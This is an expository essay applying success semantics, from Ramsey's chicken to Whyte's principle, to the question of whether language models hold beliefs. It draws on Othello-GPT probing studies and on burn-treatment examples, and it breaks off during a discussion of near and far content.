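# Success semantics and the question of belief in language models trained on text

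## What does success semantics say a belief is, and how is a language model trained?

Success semantics is a theory in the philosophy of mind about what gives a belief its content, such as what makes one brain state a belief that it is raining and another a belief that the shops are shut. According to the theory, a belief is about whatever must be true for the believer to get what they want by acting on it. Its defenders want an account that fits with natural science, so they try to explain what makes a state about something in terms of causes and effects, without assuming aboutness at the start.

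They had people and animals in mind, creatures that want things and act to get them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a harder case. A model is first trained to predict text, and at that stage the only measure of its success is how well it predicts. Yet people say that chatbots believe things, or that they know better and lie, and these claims are literally true only if something inside the system has content that can be true or false.

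### Ramsey's chicken and Ramsey's map

Success semantics grew from a remark in Ramsey and Moore's *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium in which Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, gave the first paper and G. E. Moore replied. Ramsey wanted to know what goes on in someone who makes a judgement. He thought truth was fairly easy to explain, because calling a statement true adds nothing to making it. The harder question, in his view, was why a given state of mind is the judgement it is and not another, and he thought that answering it would also solve the problem of truth.

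The simplest case is a chicken that has eaten caterpillars of a certain sort, suffered for it, and now avoids them. One can say that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that it avoids them because of that experience. Ramsey connected this behaviour with poison in particular by suggesting that avoiding the caterpillars is useful to the chicken if, and only if, they really are poisonous. If they are harmless, the chicken misses a meal. He then generalised that any actions that are useful exactly when p holds might count as a belief that p, and that the belief is true if p.

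On this view, usefulness determines what the chicken's belief is about, but whether the belief is true depends on what the caterpillars are actually like. This is very different from the crude doctrine that a belief is true when it is useful to hold.

Ramsey then turned from the chicken to the beliefs he preferred to discuss, those that people express in words and consciously assert or deny. He gave a different account of these, in which the believer has words joined together in the mind, along with what he called a feeling of belief. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) warns against taking "feeling" as a private sentiment; he meant something closer to an act of assertion.) He still linked belief to action. In his half of the Ramsey and Moore symposium, he wrote that beliefs matter for their causes "and more especially their effects", and he ended by defining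 the meaning of a sentence through the actions to which asserting it would lead. He added that he was certain of this, "but of nothing more definite". The criterion "useful if and only if p" was therefore originally an account of creatures without language. Later philosophers extended it to all beliefs, and at least one of them, Bence Nanay, wants to restrict it again. The original restriction is awkward for anyone who hopes to apply the criterion to a system trained entirely on words.

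Ramsey gave a better image two years later, in a note of 1929 published after his death in *Foundations of Mathematics and Other Logical Essays* (1931). He described a belief of the basic kind as "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer", and contrasted such beliefs with general ones, like the belief that all men are mortal. An infinite map would be useless as a map, since every journey ends before the traveller needs its more distant parts, so he took general beliefs to be, roughly, habits of forming particular beliefs as cases arise.

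The chicken's belief shows itself in a single act, abstaining, but a traveller can use the same map to reach the mill or to keep away from it. This is possible because where things are is separate from where the traveller wants to go, and the modern theory depends on that separation.

### The principle for belief

It took decades for anyone to develop the idea. Mellor (1995), in *F. P. Ramsey*, remarks on how late philosophers took it up, and illustrates it with a pub. If I believe that the pub is open and I want a drink, I will go there, and if the pub is open I will get my drink. The version that most later writers discuss comes from Jamie Whyte's 1990 paper "Success Semantics". Its central principle, as Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, presents it, is that a belief is true under whatever condition would make sure that acting on it succeeds, no matter what the believer wants. Pair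 the belief with any desire, and if the condition holds, the resulting action gets the believer what he or she was after. Write act(B, D) for the act that belief B and desire D jointly cause. Then:

$$B \text{ has truth condition } P \text{ when, for every desire } D:\quad \text{if } P \text{ holds, } \mathrm{act}(B,D) \text{ fulfils } D$$

Taken literally, the formula allows too many conditions to count as P. If the pub being open guarantees success, then so does the pub being open on a Tuesday, but the belief is not about Tuesdays. P has to be the weakest condition that guarantees success, with nothing added that success does not require.

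The words "every desire" matter most. Suppose that Ruth, who lives by a river, is in some mental state that influences what she does near the old mill, and we want to find out what the state is about. Suppose also that we already know her desires. On Monday she wants to get to the far bank and, because of the state, she walks to the mill. On Wednesday a storm catches her by the water, she wants to stay dry, and she runs down the bank at the mill to find cover. On Saturday she is sailing downstream and wants to keep her mast up for as long as she can without breaking it, so she lowers it only when she gets to the mill.

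Monday alone settles very little. Her walk succeeds if there is a bridge at the mill, but it succeeds just as well if there is a ferry or a tunnel. For all Monday shows, the state could be the belief that there is some way across. The other two desires narrow it down:

| What is at the mill | Gets across | Stays dry | Keeps the mast up as long as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low bridge | yes | yes | yes |
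| A foot tunnel under the river | yes | yes | no |
| A ferry on a low overhead cable | yes | no | yes |
| A dense tree leaning low over the water | no | yes | yes |

Each desire rules out one alternative to the bridge that the other two allow. The tunnel is ruled out because Ruth would not have needed to lower her mast for it, the ferry because its cable would not keep off the rain, and the tree because nobody could use it to cross. Only the bridge makes all three acts succeed.

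The same thing can be put in terms of sets. Let S(B, D) be the set of circumstances in which the act that B and D cause would fulfil D. The truth condition is then what all these sets have in common:

$$\text{truth condition of } B \;=\; \bigcap_{D} S(B,D)$$

Each new desire either leaves this common part unchanged or narrows it. Ruth's three desires don't narrow it enough, because a cable ferry with a leaning tree beside it would satisfy all of them. But the ferry would not get her across if she wanted to cross at night after the ferryman had gone home. The principle therefore covers every desire the belief could serve, including desires the believer never has. A state that only ever served one desire would have vaguer content.

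Ruth's actions also depend on other beliefs, such as where the mill is and how tall her mast is. If one of those is false, she may fail even though the bridge is there. Papineau (1993), in *Philosophical Naturalism*, answers that the principle should apply to all of a person's beliefs at once, much as one solves a set of simultaneous equations. Nanay explains that a belief combines with different beliefs to produce different actions, and its content is the contribution it makes in every case, given that the other beliefs are true.

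Luck is not a great difficulty for the principle. If there is nothing at the mill but a stranger happens by with a rowing boat, Ruth gets across on a false belief. Papineau replies that the principle concerns what would guarantee success whenever someone acts on a belief of that type, and a passing stranger doesn't guarantee that. He also confines the principle to full beliefs and advises using only these to determine content. Someone who thinks a bridge is 60 per cent likely, and sets off on that basis, has no guarantee of success even if the estimate is good.

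Objectors reply that an action can fail even when all the agent's beliefs are true, because of an obstacle nobody thought of, such as a locked cupboard door.

### The principle for desire, and the circle

In the example, we took Ruth's desires as known. But a desire has content just as a belief does, since it is a desire for something. A theory meant to explain how mental states come to be about things can't take the content of desires for granted.

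Papineau pairs the principle for beliefs with one for desires: a desire is a desire for whatever the actions it prompts would be sure to bring about if the beliefs behind them were true. This second principle is plausible on its own, but the two together are circular. *Success Semantics* (Shojaeenejad 2017), a master's thesis on the theory, gives an example. A man believes that there is a desk in his room and wants exactly one desk there, so he turns down a friend's offer of another. Turning it down counts as a success because of what he wants. His desire counts as a desire for exactly one desk because the actions it prompts would leave him with one desk if his beliefs were true, and those beliefs include the belief that there is a desk in the room.

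Unlike some circles, this one is a problem, because it leaves contents undetermined. Mellor gives a small example. A woman rushes out of doors bareheaded. She may want to stay dry and expect sunshine, or she may expect rain and, for some reason, want to get wet. Either way, her act fulfils her desire if her belief is true, so both explanations satisfy both principles. Watching her on other days would rule out many such pairs of belief and desire. Papineau argues that it could never rule out all of them, because one can systematically swap what her beliefs and desires refer to, and true beliefs will still lead to satisfied desires as long as the swap is the same for both. He compares this to solving one equation with two unknowns. For example, x + y = 10 does not by itself determine x.

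Mellor recounts that Ramsey showed, in a 1926 paper, how to work out from a person's choices between gambles how strongly they believe things and how much they want them. The method takes for granted what the gambles are about, so it doesn't explain what makes a state a belief about rain.

One response is to accept that belief and desire come as a pair and define them together, as Stalnaker does in *Inquiry* (1984). Someone believes that P if they are inclined towards actions that would generally get them what they want, whatever that may be, provided that P and the rest of their beliefs were true. Someone desires that P if they are inclined towards actions that would generally make P the case, provided that their beliefs were true, whatever those may be. Stalnaker calls this approach "pragmatic" and opposes it to a "linguistic" one, which would model thought on speech. On the pragmatic approach,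 a dog can believe that its owner is at the door, because belief is a matter of how the dog is disposed to act.

Defining belief and desire together makes the circularity explicit, but it doesn't supply the further constraint needed to fix their contents. Stalnaker saw this, and brought in the causes of belief as well as its effects. On his account, a state is a belief that P partly because, when conditions are good, the believer is in it because P is the case. Papineau gets the further constraint from biology, and takes a desire to be for the result it evolved to produce. Whyte looked for the constraint in the psychology of desire itself.

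### Basic desires

Whyte's proposal, in a 1991 paper called "The Normal Rewards of Success", was that some desires get their content without any help from beliefs. These are the basic desires, and two familiar facts about wanting things pick out what they are for. Getting what one wants usually makes the desire go away, at least for a time. And if some behaviour got it, one is more likely to behave that way when the desire returns. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, puts the idea into a definition. G is what fulfils desire D when:

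- D causes some action, the action causes G, and G puts an end to D;
- the ending of D in this way makes D more likely to cause the same action in future.

In Chandler's example, a woman wants chocolate, goes to the fridge and finds some. Eating it ends the craving and makes her more likely to go to the fridge the next time she has the craving. So we can identify her desire as a desire for chocolate without mentioning her beliefs.

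The definition needs both clauses. Bertrand Russell proposed in 1921 that a desire is simply for whatever extinguishes it, but Chandler notes that the wrong things can extinguish a desire. Sour milk can kill an appetite, and a lifetime of failure can kill an ambition. The clause about reinforcement excludes sour milk because drinking it doesn't make anyone seek more of it the next time they are hungry.

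Whyte saw that the definition still failed in some cases. Someone who wants real cherries may eat good imitations, feel satisfied and return to the same stall, and the definition would then count imitations, as well as cherries, as what they wanted. Whyte therefore added that the result must keep ending the desire and reinforcing the behaviour however much sharper the person's senses became. Imitations would not satisfy someone with a sharp enough palate. Critics doubt that he could say which improvements of the senses count without first assuming what the person wants.

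Whyte hoped to use a few desires fixed in this way to work out the content of other beliefs and desires. The woman's craving for chocolate is a basic desire, so its content is already settled. Together with some other state, it causes her to go to the fridge. The trip succeeds if there is chocolate in the fridge, so by the belief principle that state is the belief that there is chocolate in the fridge. Suppose the same belief, combined with a desire not yet identified, leads her to put a child lock on the fridge door. If her beliefs are true, the lock will keep her son from getting at the chocolate, so by the desire principle she wants to keep him from getting at it. This desire can then help fix the content of further beliefs. Chandler points out that people may want to be cremated, or want their distant descendants to prosper, and that they won't be alive to be reinforced by such successes.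 These desires could get their content only by way of beliefs.

Chandler doubts that even the first step beyond the basic desires is possible, because the belief principle needs the contents of all the desires a belief can combine with, and only those of the basic desires are available at that point. Shojaeenejad tries to rescue the scheme by starting lower, with desires for sensations such as a chocolate-like taste, and building up level by level. A fake with the right taste is then no problem, because the desire was only for the taste.

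### From text predictor to assistant

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It processes text as tokens, which are usually common words or pieces of rarer ones. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The vocabulary often has a hundred thousand tokens or more. After "The capital of Australia is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Canberra". It also puts some on "Sydney", because people sometimes write that, and some on words like "a" or "not", which could continue the sentence differently.

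Training starts with trillions of tokens of existing text, such as web pages, books and computer code. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program looks up which token came next. The penalty, which engineers call the cross-entropy loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6. The program then adjusts all the weights very slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. At this stage the model's predictions have no effect on the text, because it has already been written.

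To generate text, the model runs in a loop. Software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back into the model.

When training ends, the developers freeze the weights. A user's correction becomes part of the chatbot's input and can change the next answer a good deal, but it doesn't change the weights. Chatbots that seem to remember a user from week to week generally do so because the software around the model saves notes and puts them back into its input. The company may later train a new version on the conversations it has collected. Until then, use doesn't reinforce anything in the weights, which complicates any theory that defines desire through reinforcement.

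Next-token training alone produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as if the text were a quiz. To turn it into a chat model, developers first train it, still by next-token prediction, on sample conversations in which an assistant gives good answers. In the next stage, preference training, the model writes several answers to the same request, and human raters or a second model that imitates their judgements pick the better ones. The training program then adjusts the weights to make answers like those more probable.

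Most leading models also go through outcome training, a form of reinforcement learning. The model works at length on a mathematics problem or a piece of software. An automatic check then compares the final answer with the correct one or runs the software's tests, and training makes the attempts that pass more probable. As in preference training, the model learns from text it produced itself.

An agent is a model of this kind with tools. When it writes a command in an agreed format, such as a web search or an instruction to edit a file, the surrounding software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues. Developers now do much of their outcome training with tools connected. The order of the training stages varies between companies, and the boundaries between stages have become less clear.

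In 2026, hardly anyone uses a language model that is a pure text predictor. Companies seldom deploy the base model, which serves as a stage of production and a research object. Some developers still publish base versions of their models, and researchers value them because only next-token prediction has shaped their weights. Even these are less pure than they used to be, because web text now includes a great deal of chatbot output, and developers often mix sample conversations and solved problems into the training text well before the chat stage.

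## Why does a game-playing policy fit the criterion more easily than a text predictor?

Othello, a board game, allows an easy comparison because researchers have built one system that plays it and another that only predicts moves. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move passes, and when neither player can move, whoever has more discs wins.

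A single position can illustrate both systems. Black is to move and has a disc on C6, with a white disc next to it on D6 and an empty square beyond that on E6. Black can therefore play E6 and turn D6 black. If D6 were already black, E6 would capture nothing along this row, and the move would be illegal unless it captured discs along another line. Suppose a system has an internal state that normally occurs when D6 is white. What would make that state a belief that D6 is white?

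### A policy that plays to win

The game-playing system is OLIVAW, an Othello program modelled on the Go program AlphaGo Zero (Norelli and Panconesi, 2021). Its neural network takes the board as input and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end, from −1 for certain defeat to +1 for certain victory. The network alone is a rather weak player. A search procedure uses it to look ahead through some hundreds of positions, and the program plays the move that the search ranks highest.

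OLIVAW learned from about 50,000 games against itself. After each batch, training adjusted the network to reduce this quantity:

$$L = (\omega - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_m \pi_m \log p_m \;+\; c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here v is the network's estimate of the outcome, and ω is the actual result (−1, 0 or +1) or, for some positions, the search's estimate. p is the probability the network assigned to move m, and π is the probability the search assigned to it. The last term just keeps the weights small.

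The middle term is a cross-entropy loss, the same kind of penalty that a language model gets for its next-token predictions, so a policy differs from a predictor in its targets rather than in the form of its loss. OLIVAW's network learned to match the moves that a search for winning play selected, and each new version replaced the old one only if it won significantly more of the games between them.

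The criterion fits this system fairly easily. The action is a move, and success is winning, if we grant for now that the program wants to win. The state for D6 combines with the states for other squares to produce moves such as E6, which captures a disc and may help Black win if D6 is white, but is illegal if D6 is black. The move also changes what happens next, because White has to respond to the new board. Ruth's walk to the mill had the same structure, in that it got her across the river because there was a bridge.

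OLIVAW can also be wrong in ways that hurt its results. In January 2019 it lost a match 2–1 to Michele Borassi, a former world champion. In the deciding game, its estimate of its chances fell sharply at move 43 (counting both players' moves), when Borassi found the only move that avoided defeat, which OLIVAW's search had missed. Its states for single squares are less likely to be false, because the program receives the true board as input. For one to be false, the program would have to be given a wrong board, perhaps through a faulty camera, and its moves would then fail in ways that depended on which square was wrong.

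### A predictor of legal moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on Othello games instead of English text. Its vocabulary had sixty tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four central squares start occupied). The training data were 20 million games in which a program chose legal moves at random. Each game was a list of the squares played, without the board, the rules or the result. The model, Othello-GPT, learned to predict the next square.

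A text predictor outputs probabilities, and producing them is the nearest thing it has to an action. It succeeds when its penalty is low. Suppose that Black has ten legal moves in our position, including E6. Since the moves are random, the best forecast gives each a probability of 0.1, and the average penalty is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. If an internal error makes the model treat D6 as black, it will give E6 a very low probability, say 0.001, and split the rest evenly among the other nine moves. The average penalty then rises to about 2.67. So a state that tracks D6 also helps the predictor succeed, and it does so because D6 is white.

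During training, Othello-GPT's forecast of the next move has no effect on the game, because the training games, like any training text, were already complete. When researchers let it generate whole games, its moves affect what follows. But its training never depended on how such games turned out, and nothing in that training favoured one player over the other.

### What the experiments found inside Othello-GPT

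Othello-GPT almost always predicts legal moves. Li and colleagues found that, on games that were not in its training data, its most probable move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, against 93 per cent for the same network before training. To test whether it had memorised games, they trained another copy on 20 million games, leaving out the quarter of all possible games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. The copy's error rate on games it could not have memorised was still 0.02 per cent.

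For each square, they then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activations whether the square was black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time. The same kind of probe on an untrained network was wrong about 26 per cent of the time, so the probes were not just computing the board from traces of the moves.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues also intervened. In 2,000 test cases, they edited the activations partway through the computation until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. Without the edit, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors for positions that legal play can reach and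 2.59 for positions that it can't. With the edit, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06. The model therefore uses the activations that the probe reads to predict moves, and does so correctly even for boards that no legal game could produce.

The first probes had to be nonlinear, which left some doubt about how directly the model encodes the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) removed most of that doubt by changing the probe's labels. The network encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a simple linear probe works when its labels make the same distinction. OLIVAW's designers built in this distinction by giving their network every board from the mover's side. So in both systems the state in our example is closer to "D6 holds an opponent's disc" than to "D6 is white".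 *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the basic finding with seven language models of different designs and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) later concluded, in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, that Othello-GPT probably works out the state of the board by combining a great many local rules. One rule is that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then the discs on B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the error. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. In three of the later layers, Lin and colleagues found single-purpose neurons that detect three quarters of these patterns almost without error.

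Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* and found that short logical rules described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. In 7.7 per cent of cases, switching off the neurons for a given pattern nearly eliminated the move that the pattern made legal. The figure was 0.8 per cent when a different pattern made the same move legal. The model still predicted the move in most cases, so other mechanisms must contribute too. The rules are also less reliable late in the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves reaches 7.1 per cent by move 58.

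Under success semantics, I think a patchwork of rules counts only slightly against saying that the model represents the board, because what a state represents depends on what it does, however the system computes it. A reader who replied to Lin and colleagues also pointed out that any fast parallel computation looks like a mass of local checks when examined closely. Replaying a game move by move can take sixty steps, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers.

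The training data matter more. Li and colleagues had trained a second model on about 110,000 championship games, and its activations also carried much information about the board. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave both models pairs of openings that lead to the same board and checked whether each model allowed the same continuations after both openings. The model trained on random games scored 0.98 out of 1, and the championship model scored 0.00. They also had the models play out games while randomly replacing a tenth of the moves with other legal ones. The random-game model still produced fully legal games 97 per cent of the time, but the championship model did so only 5 per cent of the time. The championship model was trained on far less data, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the kind of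 game.

### Why this predictor needs the board

In the random games, the board completely determines the best possible forecast. If n moves are legal, each should get a probability of 1/n, and every other move should get zero. Who is playing and how well they play make no difference. A predictor that works out the board needs no other information, and one that gets the board wrong makes worse forecasts.

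The list of moves also determines the board. These games never had a physical board, and anyone who knows the rules can work out the colour of D6 from the list. So the model cannot be right about the text and wrong about its world. This is a very favourable case for a predictor, and small changes to the data make it less so. In championship games, for example, the next move depends on both the board and what a strong player would choose.

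Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, made another such change by training single models on a mixture of two games. One was standard Othello. In the other, a move flips only the outermost two of the trapped discs. Many lists of moves are legal in both games but leave different boards, so the list no longer settles what is on D6. Write s for the moves so far, g₁ and g₂ for the two games, and n₁ and n₂ for the numbers of legal moves in each. The best forecast for a move m is then:

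$$P(m \mid s) = P(g_1 \mid s)\,\frac{[m \text{ legal in } g_1]}{n_1} + P(g_2 \mid s)\,\frac{[m \text{ legal in } g_2]}{n_2}$$

The square brackets stand for 1 if the move is legal and 0 if it isn't. If both games are equally likely, and E6 is one of ten legal moves in standard Othello but illegal in the other game, the best probability for E6 is 0.05. That is too low for standard Othello and too high for the other game. The most successful forecast no longer matches either board, because it also has to allow for uncertainty about which game produced the list.

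The mixed models learned to do this. Their later layers carried a reliable estimate of which game was in progress, and the researchers could change it. They measured the probability the models gave to moves legal in only one of the games. Pushing a small circuit one way raised standard Othello's share of that probability from 0.48 to 0.68, and pushing it the other way lowered the share to 0.01.

Ordinary text is much further from the favourable case than Othello transcripts are. The rules of Othello keep illegal moves out of the transcripts, but the web contains many false sentences, and a good predictor of web pages has to give them some probability. Othello-GPT shows that training on prediction alone can produce states that track a world and guide output. Because an Othello transcript can't misdescribe its game, this result leaves open what happens when the training text can be false.

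In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) use Othello-GPT as a case study in a wider argument that language models represent the world. They grant that pretraining puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the world or the truth, and that any representations of this kind must arise because they help with prediction. In Othello, we can see exactly why they help.

We also cannot tell from probes alone which kind of success a state serves. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) compares two Go networks, one trained to imitate human moves and one trained by reinforcement. It tested how well probes could identify positions where particular Go terms applied, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For "pincer", an attack on a stone near a corner, both networks scored 0.91. The imitation and reinforcement networks scored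 0.70 and 0.74 for "wall", and 0.67 and 0.73 for "eye", a surrounded empty space. The reinforcement network had a slight advantage on several terms, but the two encoded much the same things. According to success semantics, their states could still differ in content, because content depends on what the states help to achieve.

### Is one game enough?

We have assumed so far that OLIVAW's state is about a disc on D6. Nye and Yoldas (2021) would object. In *Artificial Moral Patients*, they argue that people could owe moral duties to an artificial system only if it had real representations and goals, which they define using Whyte's version of success semantics. Their example of a system that falls short is a chess program. When a person thinks about moving a piece, the thought has parts that are also useful outside chess, such as for packing the set away or looking for a lost pawn. The program's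 states do nothing outside chess, so Nye and Yoldas conclude that they lack "truly determinate" content, and that people describe them as being about pieces and winning only because of the purposes for which they built or use the program.

A simpler game shows why this objection is serious. Two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, without repeats, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Arranging the numbers in a magic square, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, turns the game into noughts and crosses. A program that plays one game perfectly also plays the other perfectly, given a way of translating its inputs and outputs. Its successes are the same whether its state is about holding the centre square or about holding the number 5. Likewise, nothing in OLIVAW's play distinguishes discs on squares from any other set of things that follows the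 same rules.

One reply is to appeal to causes, as Stalnaker did. If a camera pointed at a wooden board normally puts the program into the state, then the state is about the board. This may well be right, but on this account success alone doesn't fix the content.

The other reply is to widen the range of goals, which could reduce two kinds of vagueness about what the program's states represent. The first arises inside the game. If Black is ahead by twenty discs with one move left, the colour of D6 makes no difference to who wins, so winning doesn't require a state that represents it correctly. A program that could also play to lose, to win by exactly two discs, or to hold as many edge squares as possible would need to get individual squares right in many more positions. These goals would narrow the content from something like "the position favours E6" to "D6 holds an opponent's disc". The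 second kind of vagueness is whether the states are about discs or numbers. Goals within the game can't settle this, since each can be translated from one version of the game into the other. That would take goals outside the game that apply to discs but not to numbers, such as picking up the disc on D6, replacing it if it is chipped, or setting up a second board to match.

A program with many goals fits the criterion only if the same state guides its actions for all of them, rather than a separate mechanism for each. One could test this with the kind of intervention that Li and colleagues used, editing the state for D6 and then giving the program a series of goals, including some it never trained on. One would then check whether it chooses, for each goal, the action that would achieve that goal if D6 matched the edited state.

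Nobody seems to have run quite this test on a policy like OLIVAW, and the related evidence about predictors is mixed. Chawla and colleagues found that the mixed models reuse their board states across games. A probe trained on standard Othello could edit the board for a game with different rules almost as well as a probe trained on that game. The board states therefore have some breadth of use, but the models still use them only to forecast legal moves.

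In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave Othello predictors a little extra training on new tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board, then tested whether the models generalized based on the board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the type of network used in most language models) that had learned to predict moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for treating different boards differently. The same network with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Models tended to treat boards that allow the same next moves as if they were the same board. When the researchers trained a model to draw the board, it often got squares wrong but still drew a board with the right legal moves.

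Success semantics would lead us to expect roughly this result from a system that uses its states for only one purpose. The predictor needs only the information that determines the next move, so its states are no more specific than that task requires. The result is not conclusive, because extra training changes the weights, and the test therefore measures what a model learns easily rather than what its existing states can already do. Still, it gives the doubt about narrow systems some empirical support.

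Nye and Yoldas ask for a "wide variety" of goals but don't say how wide. The theory is stated in terms of every desire a belief could serve, and it doesn't set a threshold either. Three desires weren't enough to rule out that Ruth's belief was about a ferry beside a leaning tree. Ramsey's chicken used its state for only one purpose, and Ramsey still called that state a belief about poison. It seems better to treat the determinacy of content as a matter of degree. OLIVAW's state then has a truth condition, but a coarser one than the English sentence "D6 is white" suggests, and a policy with more goals would have states with more exact content.

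In 2021, Nye and Yoldas thought it extremely unlikely that any existing AI system was flexible enough. They expected exploration robots and personal assistants that work across many domains to be the first with the necessary breadth. Assistants built on language models now write software, search the web and manage files, so narrowness is no longer the obvious objection to them. It is harder to say whether they have goals of their own that this work serves.

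## Can accurate prediction of text count as success?

In training, a base model only predicts text, so its task is narrower than OLIVAW's or an assistant's. The simplest way to apply success semantics to it is to treat each prediction as an action and a low cross-entropy loss as success, and to assume for now that the model wants a low loss. This proposal is attractive because the loss is exact and trillions of small successes and failures have shaped the model's internal states. If a state helps to produce good predictions, we should be able to use Whyte's principle to work out what the state is about.

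### What guarantees a good forecast

Suppose a model has processed the words "The capital of Australia is" and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9. If the next word is "Canberra", the penalty is about 0.11. Any other word has a probability of at most 0.1, so its penalty would be at least 2.3. If a penalty below 0.2 counts as success, applying Whyte's principle means finding the weakest condition that guarantees a penalty that low.

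The forecast is sure to succeed if the next word is "Canberra", even if Australia moved its capital last week and the writer hasn't heard. Canberra's being the capital doesn't guarantee success, since the writer may be mistaken or joking, or may be about to write "a planned city". So under the principle, the state behind this forecast has a content about text, roughly that "Canberra" comes next.

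Many forecasts spread their probability more widely, so no single word makes them a clear success. One has to judge them over many similar passages. If each word turns up as often as the forecast implied, no other single forecast would have had a lower average penalty over those passages. This success condition is also about text. Ruth's different desires narrowed the content of her belief from "some way across" to "a bridge", but the predictor has at most one desire, so no second desire can narrow its content from words to the things they describe.

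### One question in three kinds of text

The gap between true and likely text is easy to see in a medical example. Someone asks what to put on a fresh burn, and the correct answer is cool running water. The question appears in a first-aid textbook, on a forum for folk remedies, and in a novel set on a farm in 1880. Suppose, for illustration, that the answers in such texts have these frequencies:

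| Where the question appears | Cool water | Butter | Goose fat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Forum | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Novel | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The best forecast for each text matches that text's row. On the forum, this forecast has an average penalty of 0.86, while a model that used the textbook's row because that row favours the correct answer would average 2.94. In the novel, the figures are 0.93 and 3.52. The successful forecast differs across the three texts even though the facts about burns are the same.

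Textbooks can also be wrong. Until the 1980s, they commonly attributed stomach ulcers to stress and excess acid, but most ulcers come from a bacterium or from painkillers such as aspirin. A model predicting a textbook from 1975 gets a lower loss by predicting this mistake.

Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that a question put to a model is really about which words are likely to come next, whether people see the answer as a fact about the world or a fact about a story. For example, given the start of a sentence about the first person on the Moon, a model continues with "Neil Armstrong". Given one about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed, it continues with "the Shire".

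### Truth as a means to prediction

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that this argument overlooks the difference between ends and means. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about companies to make one. Similarly, keeping track of what is true may be a good means of predicting words. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a physics textbook, which is easier to predict for a system with some grasp of physics.

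The reply also applies to the burn example, in the forum and the novel as well as the textbook. Someone on the forum may warn the others to use cold water, and a doctor in the novel's next chapter may scold the cook. A state that tracks what helps a burn could therefore lower the loss on all three texts.

Success semantics even seems to allow this. Ruth's belief about the bridge got its content from what it contributed when her other beliefs were true. Suppose a model has a state W, which raises the probability of "cool water" when another state indicates that the writer is a competent doctor. If cool water is best for burns, and the writer is a competent doctor giving advice, the forecast will succeed. So it seems that W could be the belief that cool water is best for burns.

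But W could also mean that competent people *recommend* cool water for burns. This also guarantees success, and it doesn't need the first reading's assumption that competent people are right. Whyte's principle selects the weakest sufficient condition, so it favours this second reading. In the ulcer case, the first reading implies that a model that predicted the 1975 textbooks well had two false beliefs, one about ulcers and one about the reliability of textbooks, which happened to cancel out on page after page. The model was right about what textbooks recommend, and the second reading counts that as its belief.

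Ramsey's phrase was "useful if and only if", and W, read as a belief about burns, fails in both directions. A state of this kind can be useful when it is false, as with ulcers, and useless when it is true, as in a forum thread where nobody mentions water. Assuming normal conditions, as the chicken's case does, would help only if text by honest and informed writers were the normal case for a predictor. Nothing in pretraining makes it so, since a token from a novel counts for as much as a token from a textbook.

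The comparison with the investor is also less helpful than it seems. If profit were her only desire, her state about a company would lead to success when its share price rose, even if the company itself did badly. The state is about the company because it can also guide her other decisions, such as whether to take a job there. But a pure predictor has no use for W beyond prediction.

The reply establishes that W can carry information about burns. On one common definition, a state carries information about something if its presence makes that thing more probable, as smoke does with fire. Doctors' experience with burns influences what they write, which influences the model. But a printed page on burns carries the same information, and nobody thinks the page has beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann claim only that we should take seriously the possibility that language models have beliefs, and that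 the question should be settled largely by experiment. They note that philosophers have modelled situations in which evolution favours false beliefs, or favours fixed behaviour over forming beliefs.

### Near and far content

The choice between "cool water is best" and "people recommend cool water" raises an old problem about mental content. A state usually lies at the end of a chain of causes, and the problem is to determine which link the state is about. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the toad, which has a visual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects. Toads with this state caught more flies. The philosopher Karen Neander holds that the state represents a small, dark, moving object, which is the nearer link in the chain. The rival view is that it represents food, which is farther back.

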